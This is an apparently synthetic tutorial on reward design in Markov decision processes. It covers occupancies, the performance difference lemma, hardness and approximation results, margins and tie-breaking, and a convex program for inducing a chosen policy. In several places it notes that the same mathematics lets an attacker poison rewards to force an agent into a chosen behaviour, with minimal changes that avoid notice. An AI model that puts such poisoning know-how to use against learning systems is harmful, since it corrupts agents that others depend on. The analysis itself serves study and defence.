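# Designing rewards to steer a planning agent: computational hardness and achievable approximation guarantees

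## Background: planning agents, rewards and what it means for a problem to be hard

Reward design is the problem of changing the payoffs in a decision process so that an agent that maximises them behaves as a designer wants. The designer cannot act in the agent's place and can influence it only through the reward function. Changing the rewards can take money, if they are coupons or prizes, or can mean departing from a reward function that described a task somebody cared about. The agent plans using its knowledge of the process and the current rewards, and follows a course of action that is optimal for them or within a stated distance of optimal. The theory concerns how little the designer can spend, or change the reward function, to bring about a wanted behaviour, and how much computation it takes to find that minimal change.

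Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, knew of no earlier work on the computational question. One of their examples is a teacher with a limited number of gold stars, who may hand out rewards but not punishments. They noted that a linear program suffices to induce one particular behaviour, and proved that finding the best behaviour the teacher can induce with the available gold stars is NP-hard. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, then worked out the case of a single behaviour fixed in advance. Ma and colleagues (2019) and Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) applied the same mathematics to security, studying how little an attacker must change a reward function to force an agent into behaviour of the attacker's choosing. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through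 Reward Design*, instead studied a designer who only rules out certain actions and accepts any well-performing behaviour that avoids them. This problem is NP-hard, even to approximate, although its requirement is looser than forcing one chosen behaviour.

### States, policies and scores

The standard model is a finite Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set $S$ of states and a finite set $A$ of actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives the agent a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves it to state $s'$ with probability $P(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A distribution $\sigma$ gives the probability of starting in each state.

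A deterministic policy $\pi$ assigns one action, $\pi(s)$, to every state. Suilen and Pérez (2026) recall in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* that there is always such a policy that achieves the highest discounted reward, even if the agent may also randomise or let its choice depend on the past.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives in one step and about 0.005 if it arrives in fifty.

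The score of a policy is its expected discounted reward, multiplied by $1-\gamma$:

$$\rho^{\pi} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ is there because the weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. After the rescaling they add up to one, and the score is a weighted average of the rewards along the way. The same weights define the occupancy of a state, which is the discounted share of time that the policy spends there:

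$$\mu^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr(s_t = s).$$

Occupancies turn the score into a plain sum over states, $\rho^{\pi} = \sum_s \mu^{\pi}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$. The last quantity is the Q-value, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',\pi(s')).$$

Q-values do not carry the factor $1-\gamma$, which is easy to forget when moving between the two.

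A small example illustrates all of these. The agent starts in state $s$ and has two actions. *Risky* gives a reward of 2 and ends the process. *Safe* gives a reward of 0 and leads to a second state, $u$, where the only action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. When the process ends, the agent moves to a final state where it stays forever and receives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, so $Q(s,\textit{risky}) = 2$ and $Q(s,\textit{safe}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. A planning agent takes *risky*, and a designer who prefers *safe* must close a gap of 1.1 between the two values.

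| Policy | Occupancy of $s$ | Occupancy of $u$ | Occupancy of the final state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *risky* | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| *safe* | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The final state has most of the weight because the agent never leaves it, but it adds nothing to the score. For *safe*, the sum over states is $0.1 \times 0 + 0.09 \times 1 = 0.09$, which equals $1-\gamma$ times the Q-value of 0.9.

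### The difference between two policies

Most of the bounds on the cost of steering an agent rest on one identity, which relates the scores of two policies to their Q-values. For any two deterministic policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$\rho^{\pi_1}-\rho^{\pi_2}=\sum_{s}\mu^{\pi_1}(s)\,\bigl[\,Q^{\pi_2}(s,\pi_1(s))-Q^{\pi_2}(s,\pi_2(s))\,\bigr].$$

The difference in score between $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ is the weighted sum, over states, of the gain from taking $\pi_1$'s action once and then following $\pi_2$, compared with following $\pi_2$ throughout. The gains are computed from $\pi_2$'s Q-values and weighted by $\pi_1$'s occupancies. Researchers call this the performance difference lemma, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford (2002) with one of the first statements of it for discounted rewards.

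*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) has a version of the following proof. If $V(s)$ is the value of following $\pi_2$ from state $s$ onwards, then the expected gain recorded at step $t$ when the agent follows $\pi_1$ is the expectation of $R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. When we multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and sum over all steps, every $V$ term except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. This leaves the discounted reward of $\pi_1$ minus the starting value of $\pi_2$, and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the difference in scores.

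In the example, with *risky* as $\pi_1$ and *safe* as $\pi_2$, the two differ only in state $s$, so the identity gives $0.1 \times (2 - 0.9) = 0.11$, which matches $0.2 - 0.09$.

The identity has two uses in reward design. First, it lets us check optimality one state at a time. If the action that $\pi_2$ prescribes in each state has the highest Q-value under $\pi_2$, then every bracket is zero or negative for any $\pi_1$, so no policy can score higher than $\pi_2$. An MDP with 20 states and 5 actions has $5^{20}$ deterministic policies, about 95 trillion, but 100 Q-values are enough to show that a given policy is optimal.

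Occupancy also determines how large a gap in Q-values is needed to produce a given gap in score. If the designer wants *safe* to beat *risky* by 0.05 in score, and the occupancy of $s$ is 0.1, then $Q(s,\textit{safe})$ has to exceed $Q(s,\textit{risky})$ by 0.5. If the same choice came up only after fifty steps, the occupancy would be about 0.0005 and the designer would need a gap of about 97. Enforcing a margin in score therefore takes a larger Q-value gap at states that the agent reaches late or seldom. This is why the bounds of Banihashem and colleagues have a denominator containing $\mu_{\min}$, the smallest positive occupancy that any deterministic policy gives to any state. In the example, $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.09.

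### The agent's own problem is easy

Given the rewards, how long does it take to find an optimal policy? Trying all of them is hopeless even at 20 states, but a linear program avoids the enumeration. (A linear program minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.) It has one variable $v(s)$ per state:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s v(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v(s) \ge R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,v(s') \;\text{ for all } s, a.$$

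The constraints require each $v(s)$ to be at least the value of every action available in $s$, and the minimisation lowers $v(s)$ until it equals the value of the best one. In the example, the constraints on $s$ are $v(s) \ge 2$, from *risky*, and $v(s) \ge 0.9\,v(u)$, from *safe*, and the constraint on $u$ is $v(u) \ge 1$. The solution is $v(u) = 1$ and $v(s) = 2$. The constraint for *risky* holds with equality, so *risky* is the optimal action in $s$.

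The linear program has one inequality per state-action pair, and general algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Zhong and Ye (2026) review further results in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. If the discount factor is fixed, the number of arithmetic operations need not depend on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Policy iteration, a popular alternative that evaluates a policy, switches to better actions and repeats, is also polynomial at a fixed discount, but it can need exponentially many rounds when the discount factor is part of the input. Linear programming remains polynomial in that case.

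When a reward design problem is hard, the difficulty does not come from the agent's planning. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* for a designer with a budget for bonuses. Without bonuses, the problem is easy because the only task is to find the agent's optimal policy. It becomes hard when the designer must choose the bonuses and the policy they induce together.

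### What hardness means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. The class NP contains those whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the evidence takes to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

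Reward design fits this pattern. Suppose we ask whether some set of bonuses within a budget leads the agent to a policy worth at least a certain amount to the designer. The evidence for a "yes" is the bonuses and the policy. To check it, we add up the bonuses, confirm that the policy is optimal for the agent and compute its worth to the designer. These steps are quick because the agent's own problem is easy.

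A reduction from problem X to problem Y turns any instance of X, in polynomial time, into an instance of Y whose answer settles the original. A fast algorithm for Y would then give a fast algorithm for X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Because reductions can be chained, we can prove that reward design is NP-hard by reducing a single known NP-hard problem to it. The reduction must go from the known problem to reward design. Zhang and Parkes reduced from the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. Banihashem and colleagues reduced from a problem about covering a set exactly with three-element subsets.

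Hardness claims about reward design rule out fast algorithms only if P and NP are different, or if a similar unproved assumption holds. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. They quote the theorist Scott Aaronson, who felt in November 2026 that a proof is "not far", whereas Fortnow does not expect to live to see one.

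NP-hardness is also a statement about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem both exactly and quickly, but the instances a particular designer faces may still be easy. Fortnow writes in a post on Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers work fine on the problems people care about.

### Settling for nearly optimal

If the exact optimum is too hard to compute, a designer might accept a provably good approximation. An algorithm's approximation ratio is the largest factor by which its result can be worse than the optimum. For a minimization problem whose optimal value is 4, an algorithm with ratio 1.5 returns a design with a value of at most 6. An approximation algorithm's guarantee must hold for every instance, whereas a heuristic may only have done well in some tests.

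Some problems are hard even to approximate. The usual proof is a gap result, which reduces a known hard problem to the design problem so that "yes" and "no" instances have widely separated optimal costs. Suppose "yes" instances become design problems with an optimal cost of at most 1, and "no" instances become design problems with an optimal cost above 10. An algorithm with ratio 10 would return a cost of at most 10 on every "yes" instance and above 10 on every "no" instance, so its answer would solve the hard problem. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm has ratio 10 unless P equals NP. Banihashem and colleagues prove a result of this type for their designer. Their factor grows with the number of states and actions, so the result is considerably stronger than one for a fixed ratio of 10.

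Other NP-hard problems are much easier to approximate. The best one can ordinarily hope for is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS), which accepts any desired relative error and runs in time polynomial in the input size and one over the error. Ben-Porat and colleagues give a scheme for decision processes that branch like a tree. Its running-time bound grows with the cube of one over the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by eight. The error applies to the budget, so the designer gets at least the best value available for a budget of $B$ but may have to spend $(1+\alpha)B$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen error.

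A two-sided guarantee, often called "bi-criteria", allows error in two quantities at once. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove one for deterministic processes that last $H$ steps. With precision $\delta$, the designer may exceed the budget by up to $H\delta$ and fall short of the best value by up to $H\delta$. With ten steps, a precision of 0.01 and a budget of 5, the designer may spend up to 5.1 and get a value at most 0.1 below the best. The best value is defined as the most a designer could achieve with a budget of 5, so a budget of 5.1 might allow a higher value.

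## Stating the problem: target, cost, margin and tie-breaking

Before computing a reward design, the designer must decide which behaviour counts as success, what cost to assign to changes in the rewards, how much better the target behaviour must be than the alternatives, and what to assume about how the agent chooses between policies it finds equally good. The literature has no standard set of choices, and a theorem proved for one combination may not hold for another.

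### Three targets

Two reward functions are now in play, so $\bar R$ will stand for the original one, $R$ for the designed one and $\rho^{\pi,R}$ for the score of policy $\pi$ under $R$. Banihashem and colleagues assume that the agent may follow any deterministic policy whose score comes within a margin $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best:

$$\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)=\Bigl\{\pi : \rho^{\pi,R} > \max_{\pi'}\rho^{\pi',R}-\varepsilon\Bigr\}.$$

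A policy that falls short by exactly $\varepsilon$ is outside the set. The three main problems are then:

| Target | Objective | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| One named policy $\pi_\dagger$ | $\min_R \lVert \bar R-R\rVert_2$ | Every policy in $\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)$ takes the same actions as $\pi_\dagger$ in the states that $\pi_\dagger$ visits |
| Any admissible policy | $\min_R \max_{\pi\in \mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)} \lVert \bar R-R\rVert_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\bar R}$ | Every policy in $\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)$ is admissible |
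| The designer's own value | $\max_{b,\pi}\ \rho^{\pi,G}$ | $b\ge 0$, $\ \sum_{s,a} b(s,a)\le B$, and $\pi$ is optimal under $\bar R+b$ |

In the first problem, the designer has already picked the policy $\pi_\dagger$. The constraint covers only the states that $\pi_\dagger$ visits. A policy that differs from $\pi_\dagger$ only in states that $\pi_\dagger$ never reaches has the same score under any rewards, so no choice of rewards can rule it out.

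In the second problem, the designer lists the permitted actions for each state and accepts any policy that takes only those actions in the states it visits. The designer also gives a weight $\lambda \ge 0$ to the agent's score under the original rewards. Suppose that inducing one admissible policy costs 3 and yields an original score of 2, while inducing another costs 1 and yields 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective values are 1 and 0.5, so the designer prefers the second policy. With $\lambda = 2$, they are −1 and 0, so the designer prefers the first. The objective includes an inner maximum because several policies may lie within the margin. The cost is the same for all of them, so the maximum selects the one with the lowest original score, and the designer plans for that one. If $\lambda$ is zero and the designer permits only $\pi_\dagger$'s action in the states that $\pi_\dagger$ visits,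 and any action elsewhere, the second problem reduces to the first.

In the third problem, the designer has a separate reward function $G$ and adds bonuses $b$ to the agent's rewards, up to a budget $B$. Ben-Porat and colleagues study this problem with undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps. Their example is a navigation app that wants drivers to try less-used roads. The drivers' own rewards matter to the app only because they determine how large a coupon it must offer for a detour. Unspent budget has no value to the designer. Zhang and Parkes also fix a spending limit, but they mention a variant in which the designer subtracts the incentives from its own value.

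Some target policies cannot be made strictly optimal if rewards depend only on the state. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes an agent that can stay where it is or move between two states. If staying is optimal in both, neither state can be worth more than the other. Moving is then just as good, so no state-based reward function makes the agent strictly prefer to stay in both states. If rewards can also depend on the action, the designer can avoid this tie by rewarding staying itself.

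### What counts as cost

Recall the choice between *risky* and *safe*, where *safe* leads to a later reward in state $u$ and the discount factor is 0.9. To make *safe* win by a margin of 0.05 in score, the designer has to turn a Q-value gap of 1.1 against it into a gap of 0.5 in its favour, a shift of 1.6. Here are four ways to do it, with their cost under three measures:

| Change to the rewards | Euclidean distance | Sum of bonuses offered | Discounted payment to the agent |
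|---|---|---|---|
| Raise *safe* by 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Raise the reward in $u$ by 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.60 |
| Lower *risky* by 1.6 | 1.60 | not allowed | 0 |
| Raise *safe* by 0.8 and lower *risky* by 0.8 | 1.13 | not allowed | 0.80 |

The Euclidean distance is taken over the whole reward table, so a change counts in full even if the agent never takes the action concerned, as with the penalty on *risky*. Because the measure squares each change before adding, it also favours many small changes over one large one. The lowest-cost design under this measure changes all four rewards in the example by 0.40 to 0.44 and has a cost of 0.84. It raises *safe* and $u$, lowers *risky*, and puts a small penalty on the final state, which gives the agent a reason to arrive there a step later. Distance over the table suits a designer who wants to stay close to a specification, or an attacker who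 wants to avoid notice, but it is a poor guide to how much money is paid.

The sum of the bonuses offered is closer to a measure of money, but it can be higher or lower than what the designer actually pays. Suppose chance sends the agent to one of ten states, and the designer needs a bonus of 1 in each to get the wanted action there. The bonuses add up to 10, but the agent collects only 1 per run. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that the agent may not realise the full value of what the designer offers, and compare this to "money burning". The sum is too low when the agent returns to the same state and collects the same bonus again. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single bonus of 1 on an action that the agent repeats at every step leads to a total discounted payment of 10.

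Zhang and Parkes limit the payments themselves. They cap the expected discounted incentives that the agent collects from the start state under the induced policy, and separately cap the incentive in each state. Under this measure, rewarding *safe* costs the same as rewarding $u$, because discounting offsets the larger size of the later payment. The drawback is that the cost of a bonus now depends on the policy the agent ends up following, which the designer is still trying to determine. Zhang, Chen and Parkes, in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, allow for this dependence in a framework that also covers changes other than rewards. They cite a result by Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003) that, in games with several agents, a party that can credibly promise unlimited rewards sometimes gets the behaviour it wants without paying them.

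If the agent is still learning, the designer can also count changes as they happen. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies an attacker who alters the rewards that a learner observes, and defines the attack's cost as the total absolute size of the alterations over all steps of all training episodes. An alteration planned for a particular state adds its size to this total each time the learner visits that state, so it adds nothing if the learner never goes there.

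All these measures assign the same cost to a unit of reward in every state and for every action. Ben-Porat and colleagues extend their model to costs that vary by state and action, because persuading an employee to take on a challenging project may cost more than persuading them to do a routine task.

### Ties and margins

Requiring only that the target policy be optimal under the new rewards is too weak, because setting every reward to zero meets the requirement. Every policy then scores zero, so all policies are optimal and the agent has no reason to follow the target. The inequalities that Zhang and Parkes take from Ng and Russell (2000) describe all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, so they also allow all-zero rewards, whatever the policy.

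Minimising cost causes a milder form of the problem with the zero design, which few designers would propose. If the original rewards do not already induce the target, the minimum-cost change makes the target optimal but leaves it tied with some other policy. In the example, a designer who can only add bonuses adds 1.1 to *safe*, which makes both actions worth 2. Whether the design works then depends entirely on how the agent breaks the tie.

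Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that an agent with several optimal policies chooses the one that is best for the designer. They acknowledge that this loses generality and offer a remedy for processes without cycles. If one of the tied policies is strictly the best for the designer, a tiny extra bonus on each of its actions makes it the agent's only optimal policy. The extra bonuses double with each step further from the end of the process, so the bonus for a right action exceeds the total extra bonuses the agent could collect after a wrong one. These bonuses can total as little as the designer likes, but they add to the original ones, so a designer who has already used the whole budget needs a slightly larger one.

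The opposite assumption is that ties go against the designer. Economists face the same choice in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to an action and followers respond. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) gives the usual argument for optimism, that an indifferent follower might as well do the leader a favour, and then studies a leader who prepares for the worst response. Zhang, Chen and Parkes also plan for the worst, because their designer does not know in advance how the agent breaks ties. Pessimism is safer, but without a margin it can leave the designer with no minimum-cost design. Every bonus above 1.1 works but 1.1 itself fails, so any bonus that works can be made smaller and still work.

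A margin solves this by specifying how far the unwanted policies must score below the wanted ones. It also protects against an agent that plans slightly imperfectly. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) uses the same idea: the follower may take any action whose payoff is within a small gap of the best, and the leader plans for the worst of these. Unlike a probabilistic model of the follower, this approach does not require the leader to know how likely each mistake is. However, a margin makes the design more conservative. In the example, the margin of 0.05 in score raises the necessary bonus from 1.1 to 1.6.

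The margin's unit matters as much as its size. Zhang and Parkes require a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ between Q-values in every state, while Banihashem and colleagues require a gap in score. With a Q-value gap of 0.05, a bonus of 1.15 on *safe* is enough.

An imperfect agent can even reduce the bonus the designer needs to offer, if its imperfections favour the designer. Ben-Porat and colleagues consider an agent that will give up a small amount $\delta$ of its own value to benefit the designer. With $\delta = 0.1$, a bonus of 1.0 on *safe* is enough. If the agent might instead give up nearly 0.1 in a way that hurts the designer, the bonus has to be 1.2.

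### Why a best design exists

Banihashem and colleagues prove that their problem has an optimal design whenever at least one policy is admissible. The proof begins by constructing a design that meets the constraints. It picks one admissible policy and assigns a reward of $t$ to that policy's actions in the states it visits, and zero to everything else. That policy scores exactly $t$, because its occupancies add up to one. An inadmissible policy takes a forbidden action in some state that it visits and gets no reward there, so its score is lower by at least $t$ times its occupancy of that state. Because there are finitely many policies, a large enough $t$ makes every inadmissible policy score at least $\varepsilon$ less than the chosen one.

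In the example, $t = 0.5$ is enough. *Risky* earns nothing in $s$, where its occupancy is 0.1, so it scores 0.05 less than *safe*. This design is 2.18 away from the original rewards, while the closest design that works is 0.84 away. It still gives an upper bound on the optimal objective value, so the designer can discard any reward function so far from the original that no gain in score could make up for the distance, which leaves a bounded region to search.

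The feasible set also contains its boundary. A design is feasible exactly when some admissible policy scores at least $\varepsilon$ more than every inadmissible one. Scores are linear in the rewards, so each of these comparisons defines a region that contains its boundary, and so do finite unions and intersections of such regions. This argument relies on the strict inequality in the definition of $\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon$. If the agent might also follow a policy exactly $\varepsilon$ short of the best, the designer would need a gap strictly larger than $\varepsilon$, and there might again be no minimum-cost design.

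The objective can still jump, because policies enter and leave $\mathrm{OPT}_\varepsilon(R)$ as the rewards change. But a policy strictly inside the margin stays inside after a small enough change, so the worst case cannot suddenly improve when $R$ changes slightly. The objective is therefore lower semicontinuous, which means it always attains its minimum on a closed and bounded set.

For the bonus problem, Ben-Porat and colleagues show that every implementable policy has a minimum-cost bonus function that induces it. Since there are finitely many policies and ties are broken in the designer's favor, one of the policies within budget must be best for the designer.

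### Why small changes in the bonus can have large effects

An optimal design may exist and still be hard to find by gradual improvement. Ben-Porat and colleagues give an example with two actions, where the agent earns 1 from the first and 0 from the second, and the designer earns 0 from the first and 1 from the second. A bonus of 0.999 on the second action leaves the designer's value at 0, while a bonus of 1 raises it to 1.

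Gradient methods estimate which small change would improve the objective. At a bonus of 0.5, no small change has any effect, so the gradient is zero even though the designer is far from the best design. At a bonus of 1, the gradient does not exist. Ben-Porat and colleagues therefore rule out the conventional tools of bilevel optimisation, the study of problems that contain the solution of another problem. They note that Yu and Ho (2022) obtained a continuous problem by assuming instead that the agent plans with bounded rationality.

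In the problem of Banihashem and colleagues, the distance term varies smoothly as the designed reward changes, but the original score of the worst policy within the margin can jump. Feasibility can change just as abruptly. In the running example, a bonus of 1.59 on *safe* is infeasible, while 1.6 is feasible.

### Identifying the version of a problem

The answers to these questions determine which version of the problem a designer faces:

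- Has the designer already chosen a policy? If not, will any policy that avoids certain actions do, or does the designer have a reward function of its own to maximise?
- Can the designer lower rewards, or only add bonuses?
- Can the rewards depend on the agent's action, or only on the state?
- Does the designer pay for every change to the reward table, for every bonus it offers, or only for what the agent collects?
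- Is the cost part of the objective, or is there a fixed budget with no credit for unspent money?
- If two policies tie, does the agent choose the better or the worse one for the designer?
- Must the wanted behaviour win by a margin, and does the designer measure that margin in score or in Q-values?
- Does the agent plan with full knowledge of the new rewards, or learn them as it goes?

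## Inducing one named policy: the case that can be solved efficiently

If the designer has already chosen a policy, standard solvers can compute the smallest reward change that induces it, or one provably close to the smallest. The agent's optimal value in a state is the value of its best action, $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$, and this maximum is the only part of the planning problem that is not linear in the rewards and values. Choosing a target policy $\pi_\dagger$ removes this difficulty because it specifies which action must attain the maximum in each state. The maximum in state $s$ must then be $Q(s,\pi_\dagger(s))$, and one linear inequality for each alternative action ensures that none does better. Without a target policy, the designer must also choose which action attains the maximum in each state, and there can be exponentially many admissible combinations.

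### The program

Let $S_\dagger$ be the set of states that the target policy visits. The unknowns are the designed rewards $R$, a value $V(s)$ for each state and a Q-value for each state-action pair. Banihashem and colleagues write the problem as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{R,Q,V}\quad & \lVert R-\bar R\rVert_2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}V(s')\,P(s,a,s')=R(s,a) && \text{for all } s,a\\
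& V(s)=Q(s,\pi_\dagger(s)) && \text{for } s\in S_\dagger\\
& Q(s,\pi_\dagger(s))\ge Q(s,a)+m(s,a) && \text{for } s\in S_\dagger,\ a\neq\pi_\dagger(s)\\
& V(s)\ge Q(s,a) && \text{for } s\notin S_\dagger,\ \text{all } a
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line of constraints, the Bellman equalities, relates each Q-value to the immediate reward and the values of the possible next states. In visited states, the value equals the Q-value of the target action, which must exceed that of every other action by a margin $m(s,a)$. In unvisited states, the value only has to be at least as high as every action's Q-value.

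The discount factor and the transition probabilities are known, so every constraint is linear in the unknowns. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 220 unknowns and 200 constraints if the target visits every state.

The cost measure determines which kind of solver the designer needs. A linear cost, such as the sum of all bonuses, gives a linear program. The Euclidean distance gives a convex quadratic program, because minimising the distance also minimises its square. Both programs are convex, so a mixture of two feasible designs is also feasible, and its cost is at most the same mixture of their costs. Every local optimum is therefore global, and solvers can find the minimum in polynomial time to any desired precision.

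The designer can add further linear requirements and still solve the problem efficiently. For example, they can forbid lowering any reward, cap the reward in a certain state, or keep some rewards unchanged. If no design meets all the requirements, the solver reports this.

### The example with a margin in Q-values

In the choice between *risky* and *safe*, suppose that the designer wants *safe* to win by 0.1 in Q-value. *Risky* is ahead by 1.1, so the gap to close is 1.2. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the changes to the rewards for *safe*, for *risky* and in state $u$, and leave the final state's reward at zero. The new Q-values in $s$ are $x+0.9(1+z)$ for *safe* and $2+y$ for *risky*, and the whole program comes down to one inequality:

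$$x-y+0.9z\ \ge\ 1.2.$$

| Cost measure | *Safe* | *Risky* | Reward in $u$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | +1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Euclidean distance | +0.427 | −0.427 | +0.384 | 0.716 |

Under a linear cost, the designer looks for the reward that closes the gap most per unit of change, and a single bonus on *safe* is enough. A bonus in $u$ is less effective because the agent discounts it. Lowering *risky* by 1.2 costs the same, so the optimum is not unique unless the designer can only add bonuses.

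Under the Euclidean cost, the best change is proportional to the coefficients $1$, $-1$ and $0.9$ in the inequality. Their squares add up to 2.81, so the changes to *safe* and *risky* each have size $1.2/2.81=0.427$, and the change to $u$ is 0.9 times as large. The cost is $1.2/\sqrt{2.81}=0.716$. The absolute changes add up to 1.24, slightly more than the single bonus, but none exceeds 0.427. If the designer may also change the final state's reward, the Euclidean cost falls to 0.63.

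### States that the target never visits

The program does not specify what the agent would do in states outside $S_\dagger$. Requiring $V(s)$ to equal the best Q-value in those states would bring back the maximum that naming the policy was meant to remove. The inequality $V(s)\ge Q(s,a)$ is linear, but it allows $V(s)$ to exceed the true value of an unvisited state.

The overestimate is harmless because it can only make a departure from the target look more attractive than it is, so a margin that holds with the inflated values also holds with the true ones. Banihashem and colleagues prove this by starting from any feasible solution and repeatedly recomputing the values. The values of unvisited states can only fall, while those of visited states stay the same because the target's actions never lead out of $S_\dagger$.

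Setting the margins is harder. If the designer wants a fixed gap in Q-values, as in the example above, $m(s,a)$ is simply that gap. A margin $\varepsilon$ in score has to be converted. By the identity for the difference between two policies, a policy that departs from the target in one visited state $s$ loses at least its own occupancy of $s$ times the Q-value gap there. To make the loss at least $\varepsilon$, the program uses

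$$m(s,a)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\min_{\pi\in D(s,a)}\mu^{\pi}(s)},$$

where $D(s,a)$ contains the policies that take $a$ in $s$, agree with the target in all other visited states, and do anything at all in the unvisited ones. The denominator cannot be zero. A policy that never reached $s$ would never depart from the target, so it would visit the same states as the target, and $s$ is one of them. Finding the smallest occupancy is itself an ordinary planning problem, in which the agent pays a penalty for each visit to $s$.

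A change to the example shows why the minimum is needed. Suppose *risky* leads to a new state $w$, where the agent can quit or go back to $s$. The target is still *safe*, so it never visits $w$. A policy that takes *risky* and then quits has an occupancy of 0.1 in $s$, while one that keeps going back has an occupancy of 0.526. For a score margin of 0.05, the formula uses the smaller occupancy and requires a Q-value gap of 0.5 in $s$.

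That can be more than necessary. Suppose that in $w$ quitting is worse for the agent than going back by at least 0.45 in Q-value. A policy that takes *risky* and then quits has occupancy 0.09 in $w$, so it loses at least $0.09\times 0.45=0.0405$ there, and a gap of only 0.095 in $s$ makes up the rest. The same gap is just enough against the policy that takes *risky* and goes back. The program does not count losses in unvisited states, so its design can cost more than the true minimum.

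Policies that depart from the target in several visited states need no extra constraints. A policy that departs in $k+1$ states scores no more than the target, so by the same identity we can switch back to the target's action in at least one of those states without lowering the policy's score. The resulting policy departs in only $k$ states and scores at least as much. Repeating this step leads to a policy with a single departure, which the margins already cover.

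Banihashem and colleagues bound the extra cost of the program's design, $\hat R'$, over that of the true optimum, $\hat R$:

$$0\ \le\ \lVert \hat R'-\bar R\rVert_2-\lVert \hat R-\bar R\rVert_2\ \le\ \lVert m\rVert_2.$$

The proof starts from the true optimum, under which the target's actions already have the highest Q-values in the states it visits. Subtracting $m(s,a)$ from the reward of each alternative action in those states creates the required margins without changing the value of following the target. The modified rewards satisfy the program's constraints and are at most $\lVert m\rVert_2$ further from the original rewards than the true optimum is. The program's solution is at least as close to the original rewards, because it minimizes that distance under the same constraints.

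How useful the bound is depends on the margin and the occupancies. Suppose the target visits 20 states with four alternative actions each, and the smallest occupancy in the formula is always 0.01. A score margin of 0.05 gives 80 entries of 5 and a bound of about 45, which may be far larger than the cost itself. A score margin of 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.9. The error can also be smaller than the bound. In the original example with a score margin of 0.05, the bound is 0.5 but the error is zero, because every policy has the same occupancy in $s$.

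### When every policy visits every state

The error disappears if every policy visits every state. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) makes this assumption. A target policy then outscores every other policy by at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when it outscores by at least $\varepsilon$ each policy that differs from it in the action for one state.

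This reduces the number of comparisons from $|A|^{|S|}-1$ to $|S||A|-|S|$. With 20 states and 5 actions, 80 comparisons remain. Each is linear in the rewards, because fixing the two policies also fixes their occupancies. The set $D(s,a)$ shrinks to a single neighbour, so converting its score margin into a Q-value margin loses nothing.

Rakhsha and colleagues also give upper and lower bounds on the minimum cost. One way to induce the target is to leave its own rewards alone and lower the reward of every competing action by its Q-value advantage over the target's action plus the required margin, whenever that sum is positive. The size of this change is an upper bound. Their theorem also implies a lower bound of $(1-\gamma)/2$ times the largest such advantage. The factor is there because small reward changes can add up over time. If no reward changes by more than $c$, no Q-value can change by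 more than $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the difference between two Q-values shifts by at most $2c/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the lower bound is only 5% of the largest advantage.

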